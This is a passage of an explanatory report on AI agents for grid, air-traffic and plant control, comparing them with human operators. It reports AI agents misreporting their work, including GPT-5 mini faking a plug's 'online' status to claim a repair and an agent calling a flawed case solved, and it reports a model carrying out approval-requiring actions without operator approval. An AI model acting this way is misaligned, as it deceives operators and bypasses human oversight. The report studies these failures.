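where *Q* is the average reward the action has earned so far, *P* is the neural network's initial estimate of how promising it is, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all actions, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and two actions both have a *P* of 0.5. The search has tried one of them eight times with an average reward of 0.8, and the other once with a reward of 0.6. The formula gives 0.97 for the familiar action and 1.35 for the other, so the search looks at the neglected one next.

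Simple designs worked best. The most successful agent received a reward of 1 for every step the grid kept running and 0 otherwise. A more elaborate reward, which also counted costs, spare line capacity and closeness to the normal layout, cut survival to 4,484 of 8,064 steps, perhaps because these goals conflicted. The search kept the grid running almost as long without learned guidance as with it. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the success may come more from the search and physics-based rules than from reinforcement learning. But a reward for survival alone gives no credit for saving money or sparing equipment, so the top score is weak evidence of how well the agent did either.

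Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, found something similar when they varied how the agent's input described the same grid. Agents completed 96.7% of test scenarios when the input had one point for each active bus, and 86.7% when it had a separate point for every piece of equipment. Even the better agents failed in about one scenario in 30, which would be far too often for a real grid, although these scenarios are harder than ordinary operation.

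*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) shows that larger grids are much harder to operate. Its method trains a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each possible action, and lets the agent choose only among the actions with the lowest predicted loads. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps each agent survived, out of 2,017 (one week).

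| Grid | Random actions | Standard reinforcement learning | Dogoulis and Cordy's method | Agent adapted from the 2023 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 2 | 1,679 | 2,017 | not tested |
| 36 substations | 43 | 1,391 | 1,774 | not tested |
| 118 substations | 13 | 113 | 435 | 718 |

The best agent on the largest grid lasted about two and a half days. Besides its size, this grid was harder because it had more wind and solar power and an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at a time. In this test, the agent adapted from the 2023 winner could switch equipment but not change the output of power plants. Dogoulis and Cordy also limited their own agent to one action at a time, although the rules allowed several, and used only five test weeks for each grid. A less restricted agent might last longer, but none of those tested could run the large grid for a week. Even the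 slowest method averaged less than a fifth of a second per step, so computing speed was not the obstacle.

### GridMind and other control-room assistants

LLM agents have mostly done a different job, running the studies that engineers use to make decisions. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early example from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, and a planning agent passes it to one of two specialist agents. One finds the cheapest generation plan that meets demand within the grid's limits (optimal power flow). The other runs contingency analysis. Both get every number from a conventional solver. They also share a record of the network, its latest solution and any changes, so an engineer can ask for a higher load at one bus and then ask which failures have become most dangerous.

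The tests covered six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5, on standard networks of 14 to 300 buses. Every model solved the optimal power flow for the 118-bus network in all five attempts. This was fairly easy because the models only had to recognise the request and call the right solver.

In a harder test, the agents had to find the five lines whose loss would do the most damage. They took between 25 and 93 seconds. Five models chose the same five lines and reported a worst loading of 137% of a line's limit. GPT-5 mini chose four of the same lines and one different one, and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer and did not establish which result was right. If GPT-5 mini was right, the other five models missed the worst failure. Conventional software could have determined the right answer by ranking every outage.

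In one logged session, the solver reported success on the 118-bus network even though the generation in its summary was about 374 megawatts less than the load. The agent noticed that the two figures should match, suggested a reporting error as one possible cause and recommended checks. It still presented the case as solved, so an engineer who read only the first line would have missed the problem.

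Several other systems resemble GridMind. The unrelated *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) assesses whether a new power plant or large customer can safely connect to the grid. Mylonas and colleagues' assistant for the Greek transmission grid, built around approved tools, is closest to a control-room product because it uses real measurements. *Grid-Agent* (2025) goes further by letting LLM agents correct breaches of operating limits on simulated networks, but it describes this work as exploratory.

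| System | Network | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| GridMind, by Jin and colleagues | Standard networks of up to 300 buses | Ran studies only |
| Grid-Mind, by Shamseldein | Standard network of 118 buses | Ran studies and recommended whether to approve connections |
| Greek grid assistant, by Mylonas and colleagues | 35-bus model of the Greek grid | Ran simulations and forecasts only |
| *Grid-Agent* | Several standard test networks | Changed the simulated network to remove problems |

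The Greek assistant completed 93.7% of 590 test runs. When it chose wrongly in ordinary queries, it usually retrieved a similar data set, such as a generation forecast instead of a demand forecast, or used the neighbouring hour or day. An operator could easily overlook such an error, because the number would be correct for the data set and time it came from.

The researchers also removed the ordinary software that checks the model's requests. In all 45 runs that included actions requiring an operator's approval, the same model then carried out every such action without waiting for it. Only 39% of its answers had numbers fully supported by the data. The unapproved actions were only simulations and forecasts, but a model that ignored approval requirements in a system connected to breakers could cause real damage.

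Shamseldein's agent chose the right tool in 84% of 50 requests. Its score can't be compared directly with the Greek assistant's because the tasks, models and marking rules differ. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common test in which a hidden program recalculates the physics and marks the agent's report. In the pilot, agents search for dangerous pairs of failures on a 39-bus network. This kind of marking would have settled the disagreement in GridMind's contingency test.

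*PowerBench* (2026), another test of LLM agents in power systems, found that several leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled to combine evidence from several. This matters for grid operation, where most serious problems involve several pieces of equipment. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the data it needed, so better access to data would not have prevented them.

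### A power outage in a simulated home

In November 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez of Oregon State University published *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*. They put LLM agents in charge of a home before, during and after a power cut, and the agents issued commands themselves. The home ran on Home Assistant, real software installed in millions of homes, but its devices were simulated. These included an electric car whose battery could power the home, and critical equipment such as heating and medical devices.

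The agents received four hours' warning of the outage, one hour's warning or none. Before the outage, they could charge the car. During it, they had to keep critical devices running without draining the battery. When power returned, some devices came back switched off, with the wrong settings or not at all, and each agent had at most ten minutes and 30 steps to restore them, starting with the critical ones.

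The study tested nine models, each with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the agent to restore the home as a grid operator restores a network, by assessing its condition, identifying the faults, repairing them in order of priority and reporting the result. An automatic method called GEPA produced the other set by rewriting the basic instructions after trials on 30 other simulated homes, with eight more used for validation. Each combination of model, instructions and warning time ran 15 times with different starting charges, faults and reconnection delays, for a total of 810 runs.

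The table shows averages across all three warning times. Each cell gives the result with the basic instructions on the left and with the optimised instructions on the right.

| Model | Faults repaired (%) | Critical demand met (%) | Battery left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 → 94 | 93 → 77 | 15 → 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 94 → 94 | 84 → 62 | 20 → 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82 → 85 | 96 → 88 | 8 → 18 |
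| GPT-5 mini | 81 → 89 | 96 → 85 | 16 → 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76 → 72 | 93 → 94 | 9 → 14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 → 29 | 95 → 87 | 7 → 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37 → 4 | 92 → 94 | 7 → 7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 30 → 23 | 93 → 91 | 7 → 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20 → 13 | 93 → 89 | 6 → 8 |

The two best models repaired over 90% of the faults, while the weakest repaired a fifth. One of the top two, Qwen3.8 27B, is small enough to run on a home computer without an internet connection during an outage.

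Longer warnings helped the capable agents most. With four hours' notice and the basic instructions, the best agents added about 40 percentage points to the car's charge. Most of the others added about 20, which is roughly what the charger delivers if nobody raises its default rate. The researchers assumed the household needed 30% charge to evacuate by car. With one hour's warning or none, no model's average charge reached that level.

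In the statistical analysis, six of the nine models saved more battery charge with the optimised instructions but met less of the demand from critical devices. For Qwen3.8 27B, the charge left rose from 20% to 28%, while the share of critical demand it met fell from 84% to 62%. Saving charge could be right if the outage is long or the household has to leave, but not if it means turning off a medical device that someone needs. A single score combining both measures could have hidden this trade-off.

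In one run, GPT-5 mini tried to restore a television plug that had not reconnected. It published a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", then used that status as evidence that the repair had worked, although the plug was still unavailable. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez do not report how often this happened, but they warn that a false status for a medical device or security camera would mislead any other system that relied on it.

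The false report is a small example of misalignment, because the agent used a means that its users had not intended. The agent may have misunderstood what the message did, but the record of the run doesn't show whether it did. On a transmission grid, measurements of electrical current would probably contradict a false breaker status. A plug in a home may have no independent reading to compare with its reported status, and a supervisor who checked only that status would have accepted the repair.

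The agents also failed in more ordinary ways. One recommended charging the car but did not charge it because it overlooked a suitable tool that it had. Another turned off a refrigerator that the home's settings marked as critical. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best at repairs, once applied an outage rule after power had returned, and left the car uncharged. GPT-5 nano treated a disaster alert as a software fault and wrote a bug report.

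All the tests took place in a single hand-built home, so the averages may not hold for others. A home also has no network of lines that can overload each other. The study is better evidence on whether agents can follow a recovery procedure than on whether they could operate a regional grid.

### What the simulators leave out

Programs in the 2020 competition received the complete and accurate state of the grid, whereas real control rooms work with incomplete and sometimes wrong measurements. The programs could also test their actions on the same model that determined the result. Every leading program depended on those tests, so errors in the model would weaken the most effective part of their design. The Greek assistant did face missing data and failed services, and usually reported them correctly, but it only answered questions. In NRT-Bench, a separate test, LLM operators of a simulated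 nuclear plant face attempts to mislead them.

Programs also do worse when each one sees only part of the grid. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark that RTE's simulator also supports, divides control of substations and generators among several agents. Current methods struggled to coordinate the agents when each had only partial information. Real grids are closer to this arrangement, because neighbouring utilities control different parts and have to agree on what to do.

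Rare events are difficult to include in a simulation because someone has to think of them first. The competition's opponent disconnects lines, but it does not corrupt a network model, jam a breaker or cut off communications. *RL2Grid* notes that its demand and generation data reflect ideal conditions. The simulator limits how often a program can switch the same equipment, but engineers still disagree about how much switching real equipment can safely withstand. The simulator's five-minute steps also leave out the swings in frequency and voltage that follow a sudden fault.

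The competition also leaves out some of an operator's hardest decisions. A run ends when customers lose power, so a program can't cut off one district to save the rest of the grid and never has to restore service after a blackout. The score doesn't measure compliance with the N-1 rule, although a grid with no margin is likely to fail when the opponent disconnects a line.

The tests leave out human colleagues almost entirely. The 2021 programs could raise an alarm, but they could not ask a field crew what it saw or question a doubtful reading from a neighbouring control room. None of the tests of LLM agents required them to coordinate with people during an emergency either.

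### Whether the models were the strongest available

Most of the LLM results probably understate what the best models could do by December 2026. The Greek assistant used four open models with 12 to 35 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Shamseldein tested DeepSeek-V3, an older model, and GridMind's models date from 2025 or earlier. The Oregon State researchers deliberately included models that could run locally without the internet, and none of their nine was among the strongest available in November 2026. The main exception is *PowerBench*, which found weaknesses in several leading models.

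A stronger model might not fix every weakness. In the Greek tests, the smallest of the four models had the highest success rate, probably because the researchers had developed their instructions using that model. In the Oregon State tests, the optimised instructions made the best models worse at supplying critical devices. A utility would therefore have to test its chosen model, instructions and surrounding software together, and retest whenever any of them changed.

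## How AI compares with human operators

Almost none of the simulator tests described so far gave people and AI the same task, so their scores can't show whether AI would do better or worse than the operators it might replace. The most detailed measurements of people come from nuclear plants, and the most careful test of AI against a human standard comes from air traffic control. Both kinds of evidence are much scarcer for the power grid.

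### Error rates in nuclear control rooms

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people get a task wrong. In the simplest method, analysts watch crews in a simulator, count the errors and divide by the number of opportunities to make one. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reviews data that a Korean research institute collected from licensed operators during training on full-scale simulators. The crews dealt with emergencies such as leaks, power losses and failed pumps. They made 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities, or about one in 170.

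| Activity | Opportunities | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 22,792 | 27 | 0.12% |
| Interpreting the situation | 213 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Choosing procedure steps and giving instructions | 5,186 | 84 | 1.6% |
| Operating equipment and notifying others | 3,771 | 77 | 2.0% |

The operators rarely misread instruments, but they made errors about 17 times as often when they had to act as when they had to read. Supervisors had particular trouble telling colleagues to operate equipment, and omitted or got wrong 53 of 830 such instructions. An AI system that sent its own commands would avoid this handover, but it would have no colleague who might question a bad command.

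An error in these data is a departure from procedure that could affect safety, and most errors do not cause an accident. Crews in digital control rooms corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information but only 10 of 77 in operating equipment. Crews in older control rooms corrected 9 of 20 errors in operating equipment. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra work of finding the right screen may explain the difference between the two types of control room.

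Diagnosis is the hardest part of the job, and there is too little data to estimate the crews' error rate at it precisely. They made no errors in 12 diagnoses, but a crew that misdiagnosed one case in five would still have about a 7% chance of getting all 12 right.

Small error rates also add up over a task. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, studied an emergency in which a reactor loses the water supply that normally carries its heat away. The crew has to notice the problem, decide to start an emergency cooling procedure and carry it out. If these steps fail independently with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that the whole action fails is

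1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

One analysis of US simulator records put the failure probabilities for the three steps at 1.3%, 0.34% and 0.24%, which gives 1.9% for the whole action. The 1.3% figure is based on two failures in 155 attempts. Two other analyses of such records gave totals of 3.9% and 6.1%, partly because they made different choices about which past tasks were similar enough to count. The weakest step was noticing the problem in the lowest estimate and making the decision in the highest. Because estimates for one well-studied action differ threefold, "as reliable as a human operator" is a vague target for AI.

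### Switching errors on the grid

Grid operators have no comparable database. In 2019, Adams and Murchison wrote in *Human Reliability Analysis in the Electric Grid Domain* that, as far as they knew, nobody had applied human reliability analysis to the grid. They proposed a method but had not yet carried out the analysis.

The best available figures are old and cover only planned switching, such as disconnecting a line so that a crew can repair it. *Switching Practices Survey* (Beare, 2000), prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, collected 159 responses from 133 North American utilities. It divided each utility's yearly errors by the number of switching requests the utility handled. Among utilities with more than one request a day, the 28 with the lowest error rates reported zero to one error per 1,000 requests, and the 28 with the highest reported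 2.4 to 48.

The average transmission department in the survey handled about 4,100 requests a year. It would make about four errors a year at a rate of one per 1,000 requests, and almost 200 at 48 per 1,000. An AI system could therefore make fewer errors than the operators at one utility and many more than those at another. The true range may be narrower, because each utility defined errors in its own way and the respondents were not a random sample. The low-error group tended to have more experienced staff, but that doesn't prove that experience caused the difference.

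### Alarms, fatigue and improvisation

A single fault can set off many alarms at once, because each affected sensor passes its own limit. In the Korean data that Kim and colleagues used, operators got about 4 in 10,000 information-gathering tasks wrong under normal conditions. The error rate was about 4.5 times higher when they had urgent extra tasks, as they do early in an emergency. Software can read every alarm however many arrive, so reading alarms may be one of AI's clearest advantages, though AI would still have to work out which fault caused them.

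Fatigue is harder to measure in training exercises, because crews know that something is about to go wrong and are probably more alert than they would be near the end of a quiet night shift. Software doesn't get tired, but none of the LLM tests described so far ran long enough to show whether an agent's performance holds up over months.

The published figures also take little account of people's ability to improvise. The method that Kim and colleagues applied to the Korean data assumes that operators can't take an action missing from the procedure unless they have practised it thoroughly. Analysts need such a rule because they can't count opportunities for an action that nobody foresaw. But the rule excludes cases such as when utility staff traced a failed state estimator partly by telephoning their neighbours.

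Grid operators often need to improvise. Adams and Murchison found that unplanned switching, for example after a storm, involves more steps and more decisions than planned switching. Operators have to revise their plan as reports come in from the field, and they can misjudge the cause, choose the wrong remedy or carry out the right one badly. Errors in planned switching are mostly in execution. Managers and operators told the researchers that it takes seven to nine years in a control room to become an expert. Matching people on planned switching would therefore not show that an AI system could handle a storm.

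### Project Bluebird

Air traffic controllers do similar work to grid operators. They watch a changing system, predict conflicts and issue commands under strict rules. They must also pass regulated training, which gives researchers an existing human standard. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the UK air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter, has used it to test AI agents.

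Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the five-month course that new NATS trainees take first. The trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises and then face exercises they have not seen. The researchers recreated both sets in their own simulator. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute assessment runs. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor used the reports to grade the agent as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in four areas.

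The project tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and repeatedly adjusts it to find a safe and efficient solution. Neither agent was a language model or used reinforcement learning.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
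| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every area, so neither agent passed. Hawk did much better after seven months, in which its developers used the assessor's comments to revise its rules. For example, they made it spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. Both rounds apparently used the same three exercises, so part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

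The safety grades show why a simple count of failures can mislead, since it misses outcomes that were safe only because nothing went wrong. Aircraft on the course must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and neither agent broke this rule. But trainees also learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured this, and one unsafe instruction. The N-1 rule applies the same principle to the grid, which must stay safe even if any one component fails.

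Passing the course would not make an agent equal to a licensed controller, because the course is only the first stage of training. The agents sent instructions through software, and the researchers did not assess radio communication or the personal qualities that instructors look for in trainees. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and agreed with one another about as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees'. This agreement supports the marking method but doesn't show whether the trainees or the agents performed better.

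According to a project account published by CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, one agent failed in the first trials mainly because it lacked processing power. The developers planned to make its code faster and keep its design. Even so, a controller working in real time fails if it produces a good plan too late.

### Language models as air traffic controllers

LLM agents have done worse on a different test. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (August 2026) compared nine models with a human controller in realistic exchanges. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 1.

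A low score doesn't prove that an instruction was wrong, since two good controllers could solve the same conflict differently. The researchers therefore used an automated judge as well and had people evaluate 180 of the outputs. They concluded that the models often sounded like controllers without making the right decisions. Adding a worked example to the prompt brought the wording of eight models closer to the human controller's but did not improve the judge's scores. The largest open model did worst overall, so size alone was not enough. The study recommends keeping current language models out of the control loop and using them for jobs such as drafting routine messages.

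For a grid operator, the equivalent danger would be a switching instruction that uses perfect professional language but names the wrong line. A supervisor who judged it by how it sounded would be likely to approve it.

### Comparisons on grids and in industrial plants

No published study appears to have put licensed grid operators and an AI agent through the same emergencies. The nearest comparison is *AgentiGrid* (November 2026), in which an LLM agent set up and ran grid simulations, including simulations of the moments after a disturbance. The study ran the agent on four language models, for 120 sessions in total. In every session the agent issued the correct commands and matched the results of a simulation that a person had designed. Many earlier tests of grid assistants had worse results, but this task was fairly simple and the agent did not control a live grid. Because the study treated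 the human result as the correct answer, it also could not show whether the agent was better than the person.

There is more evidence on speed. The switching software that two European transmission companies are testing takes about a third as long as German operators do, although it leaves some of the checks to people.

Experiments on industrial plants mostly study people assisted by software. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes one that instead compared a computer model of a human operator with 11 participants. The model performed broadly like the people in bringing a process back under control after a disturbance. This shows that software can imitate a typical operator on one narrow task, but not that it could handle a new one.

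*Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It split them into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support, one of which had an AI system to advise it. The experiment can show whether the advice helps people, but not how well the AI would do alone, because no group tested that.

Human performance can also improve without AI. In *AutoGraph* (2025), six graduate students ran emergency procedures under time pressure on a full-scale reactor simulator. They used a card to verify each action in two steps, and none skipped an action. Six people are too few for a reliable error rate, and the study had no group without the card. Still, a utility deciding whether to buy an AI operator should compare it with a crew that has good procedures and checks, which may do better than its present crew.

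### People supervising AI

Decision support and supervised autonomy should be judged by how well the person and the AI perform together. Their joint performance can be worse than expected because of automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated system without checking it or to miss a problem it didn't flag.

In an experiment by Park and colleagues, licensed operators and nuclear engineering students started up a simplified simulated reactor, controlling the rods that regulate its power automatically in some runs and by hand in others. Automation reduced the number of steps, but errors were about 2.7 times as likely on the automated tasks as on the manual ones. While the automatic system raised the power, participants had to keep the core temperature below 399°C, and many of the students stopped monitoring the temperature.

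Among students alone, errors were about 4.1 times as likely. Among licensed operators, they were 1.7 times as likely, but that increase could have been due to chance. The overall result is also weak evidence because it passed only a lenient statistical test. In addition, the automatic rod control was a simple function, and people might behave differently when supervising a system that explains its actions. A good explanation could help them find errors or make them too trusting.

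If licensed operators differ from students because experience protects against this kind of inattention, a utility that hands routine work to AI may gradually lose that protection. New staff would have fewer chances to gain experience, and experienced staff would use their skills less often. Regular simulator practice could slow the loss, but it would have to include situations in which the AI is wrong or unavailable.

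Records of corrected errors also give reason for caution about relying on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. Crews in digital nuclear control rooms corrected only 13% of their errors in operating equipment, even with several trained people in the room. A person whose only job was to check an AI's commands might do better, but they would also have less to do, and commands might arrive faster than they could check them.

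Taking over from an AI is harder than approving or rejecting a single command. A grid operator who has been watching an AI for hours may have to work out the state of the grid, what the AI has changed and why it failed before choosing a remedy. An operator who had made the earlier decisions would already know most of this. The delay matters because North American rules allow at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of a regional limit. An operator who took 20 minutes to understand the situation would have only ten left to find and carry out a solution. A utility could measure the delay by stopping an AI without warning in a simulator and timing how long operators take to regain control.

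### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a utility wants to show that an AI system makes serious errors no more often than people do. If errors occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−λ*n*). The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

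For example, if people make one serious error per 10,000 hours, the AI needs 30,000 hours without one, or 3.4 years of continuous running. One serious error in that time raises the required total to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years.

This test is also very hard for a good system to pass. An AI as reliable as people would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a serious error, and one ten times as reliable would have a 74% chance. A failed test would therefore not prove that the AI was worse than people, and a utility that required a pass might reject a system that was equally good or better.

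The same formula works for tasks, with attempts in place of hours. Tests are then much shorter for frequent actions and for emergencies that a simulator can repeat.

| What the AI has to match | Human error rate | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling of a reactor, in a simulator | 1.9% to 6.1% of attempts | About 50 to 160 attempts |
| Planned switching at the best utilities | Up to 1 in 1,000 requests | At least 3,000 requests |
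| Serious control-room errors (illustrative rate) | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |

An average transmission department in Beare's survey would handle 3,000 switching requests in about nine months, so a utility could test routine work fairly quickly. By the same formula, the 120 correct sessions in *AgentiGrid* are compatible with an error rate of up to 2.5%. That limit could be higher, because the formula assumes that the sessions were independent and many of them repeated the same task.

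Running the AI in ten control rooms at once would produce 30,000 hours in about four months. But copies of the same software share the same flaws, and a four-month period may include few severe storms. The record also applies only to the version tested, so a developer that updates its model every few months would never reach 30,000 hours unless it could show that the changes did not affect safety.

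### What simulation can add

A fast simulator can produce the hours much sooner. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator that Project Bluebird built from records of more than 20 million flights. It runs up to 200 times faster than real time, and at that speed 30,000 hours would take just over six days. It also varies the speed, climb rate and response of each aircraft, so that an agent can't rely on every flight behaving as predicted.

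Those hours cover only events the simulator can produce, and Pepper and colleagues leave emergencies such as radio failures for future work. Suppose one hour in 1,000 on a real system involves a situation the simulator leaves out, and the AI makes a serious error in a tenth of those hours. These situations alone would lead to one serious error per 10,000 hours, which equals the total human error rate in the example above. The AI could still have a perfect record in the simulator, no matter how long it ran there.

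Simulation is more useful for comparing people and AI in known emergencies. A particular combination of failures may not occur in a real control room for years, but researchers can simulate it for 50 crews and 50 copies of an AI system. They can also check a simulator against reality or, as Carvell and colleagues did, against another simulator. Carvell and colleagues replayed trainees' instructions in their simulator and compared the resulting flight paths with those from a training college's simulated exercises. In each of the three exercises, at least 92% of the aircraft stayed within half the required separation distance of their original paths. This shows that the two simulators agree, but not that either matches real flights.

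A shadow trial avoids some of these limits. The AI receives live data and proposes actions, but people stay in control and its commands are not sent. According to Aerospace America, the Bluebird partners planned one with real air traffic for 2026. On a grid, a shadow trial would expose the AI to faulty sensors, outdated network models and unusual weather at no risk to customers. But once the operator and the AI choose different actions, only the operator's action affects the real grid, and researchers can only estimate the effects of the AI's choice by simulation.

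## Where AI already controls physical plant

Some AI systems already run equipment without a person approving each action. Published cases include the cooling system of a data centre, a column in a chemical plant and one unit of a gas plant. In all three, the AI adjusts a single process while people watch, which makes them examples of supervised autonomy. AI has less authority on power grids. In most uses that American and European utilities have made public, it forecasts, inspects, plans or advises, and people decide what to do.

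### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy when cooling data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but found that following its recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether the AI could achieve similar savings without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which sent its own commands. The pressure for more autonomy came partly from the operators, and busy grid operators might well ask for the same thing.

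Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system rules out combinations that would break a safety limit and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. Like the simulator that the best programs used in the grid competitions, the neural networks let the system test an action before taking it. But they learn from operating data, so their predictions are probably least reliable in conditions that have rarely occurred at the data centre.

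Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of them designed for cases where the AI is wrong. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. The data centre's local control system then checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a safety limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid causing another disturbance. Operators can override any action or end AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over. The developers also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than they could have, giving up some possible savings.

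Google compared the power needed for each unit of cooling with the historical figure. The improvement was 12% when autonomous control began and about 30% nine months later. These savings apply only to cooling. If cooling took a fifth of a data centre's electricity, for example, a 30% saving would cut the total by 6%. Because the comparison is with past performance, milder weather or newer equipment could account for part of the improvement.

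The AI also changed during those months, as its training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data for the better results. These changes make the safety record harder to interpret, because a month of safe operation is evidence mainly about the version running at the time. The published figures end in July 2018, and Google planned to widen the AI's operating range after that.

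### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has a longer published record at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR owned the plant during the first test, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. A reinforcement-learning controller sets two valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The column extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The controller has to keep the column's liquid level steady, because fluctuations can spoil the product, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam.

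Conventional automation had failed at this task because set-point control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once. Rain or snow could suddenly cool the column, and saving steam could conflict with keeping the level steady. Experienced staff therefore set the valves by hand, day and night.

Yokogawa (2022) describes three ways to use its AI in a plant. The AI can suggest target values to a person, enter target values into the existing controllers, or move the valves itself. With the second method, a conventional controller still stands between the AI and the valve. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa and JSR chose the third, which gives the AI the most authority, and they worked up to it in stages:

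1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the AI in it.
2. They checked the trained AI against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data. Experienced operators judged whether its instructions were sensible. At this stage, operators typed in the AI's valve settings themselves.
3. They connected the AI to the plant's control system. The existing emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, as did the interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. The companies also prepared a response in case the AI malfunctioned.

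The AI then ran the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa reports that the column made only saleable product and that people had to do little more than monitor it.

However, in Yokogawa's undated account of the project, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI completed its 35 days, so apparently nobody stopped it, and the staff later came to trust it and even learn from it. But an operator who sees an unfamiliar action can't quickly tell whether it is clever or a mistake. The operators at Yokkaichi had time to phone a manager, whereas a grid operator with ten minutes to clear an overload might have to decide alone.

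ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, stable operation while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and no problems. The 40% is a share of the steam that staff had used to maintain the liquid level, not of the whole plant's steam use. When the undated account was written, the AI was a routine part of operations. It kept the level within 5% of the target, and engineers were working on a new model they hoped would keep it within 2%. They could go back to the old model if the new one failed, or stop the AI and return to the normal control system if the AI itself failed.

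Yokogawa's accounts don't quite agree on how well the AI coped with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the undated account, a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but if they are the same one, the claim that the AI can handle a modified plant is weaker than it looks.

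A year without problems is also limited evidence of reliability. By the formula for clean records used earlier, 840 hours without a serious error is compatible with a true rate of up to one error in 280 hours. The version that started in April 2022 had run for roughly 8,000 hours when ENEOS Materials adopted it, which lowers the limit to about one in 2,700 hours. A utility would need almost four times as many clean hours to show that this version matches the illustrative human rate of one serious error in 10,000 hours. The column may well have reached that total since then, but Yokogawa's accounts don't include how many hours each version ran or how often staff switched the AI off.

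### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

The successor to the Yokkaichi project is closer to critical infrastructure. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents, based on the same reinforcement-learning method, were directly controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant, owned by the Saudi energy company Aramco. This process uses a liquid amine to absorb carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from raw natural gas, then heats the amine with steam to drive the gases out so that the plant can reuse the amine.

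The preparation resembled that at Yokkaichi. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa first trained the agents on a simulator, then checked their reliability and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. It extended their control in three phases until they ran the core of the process. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use.

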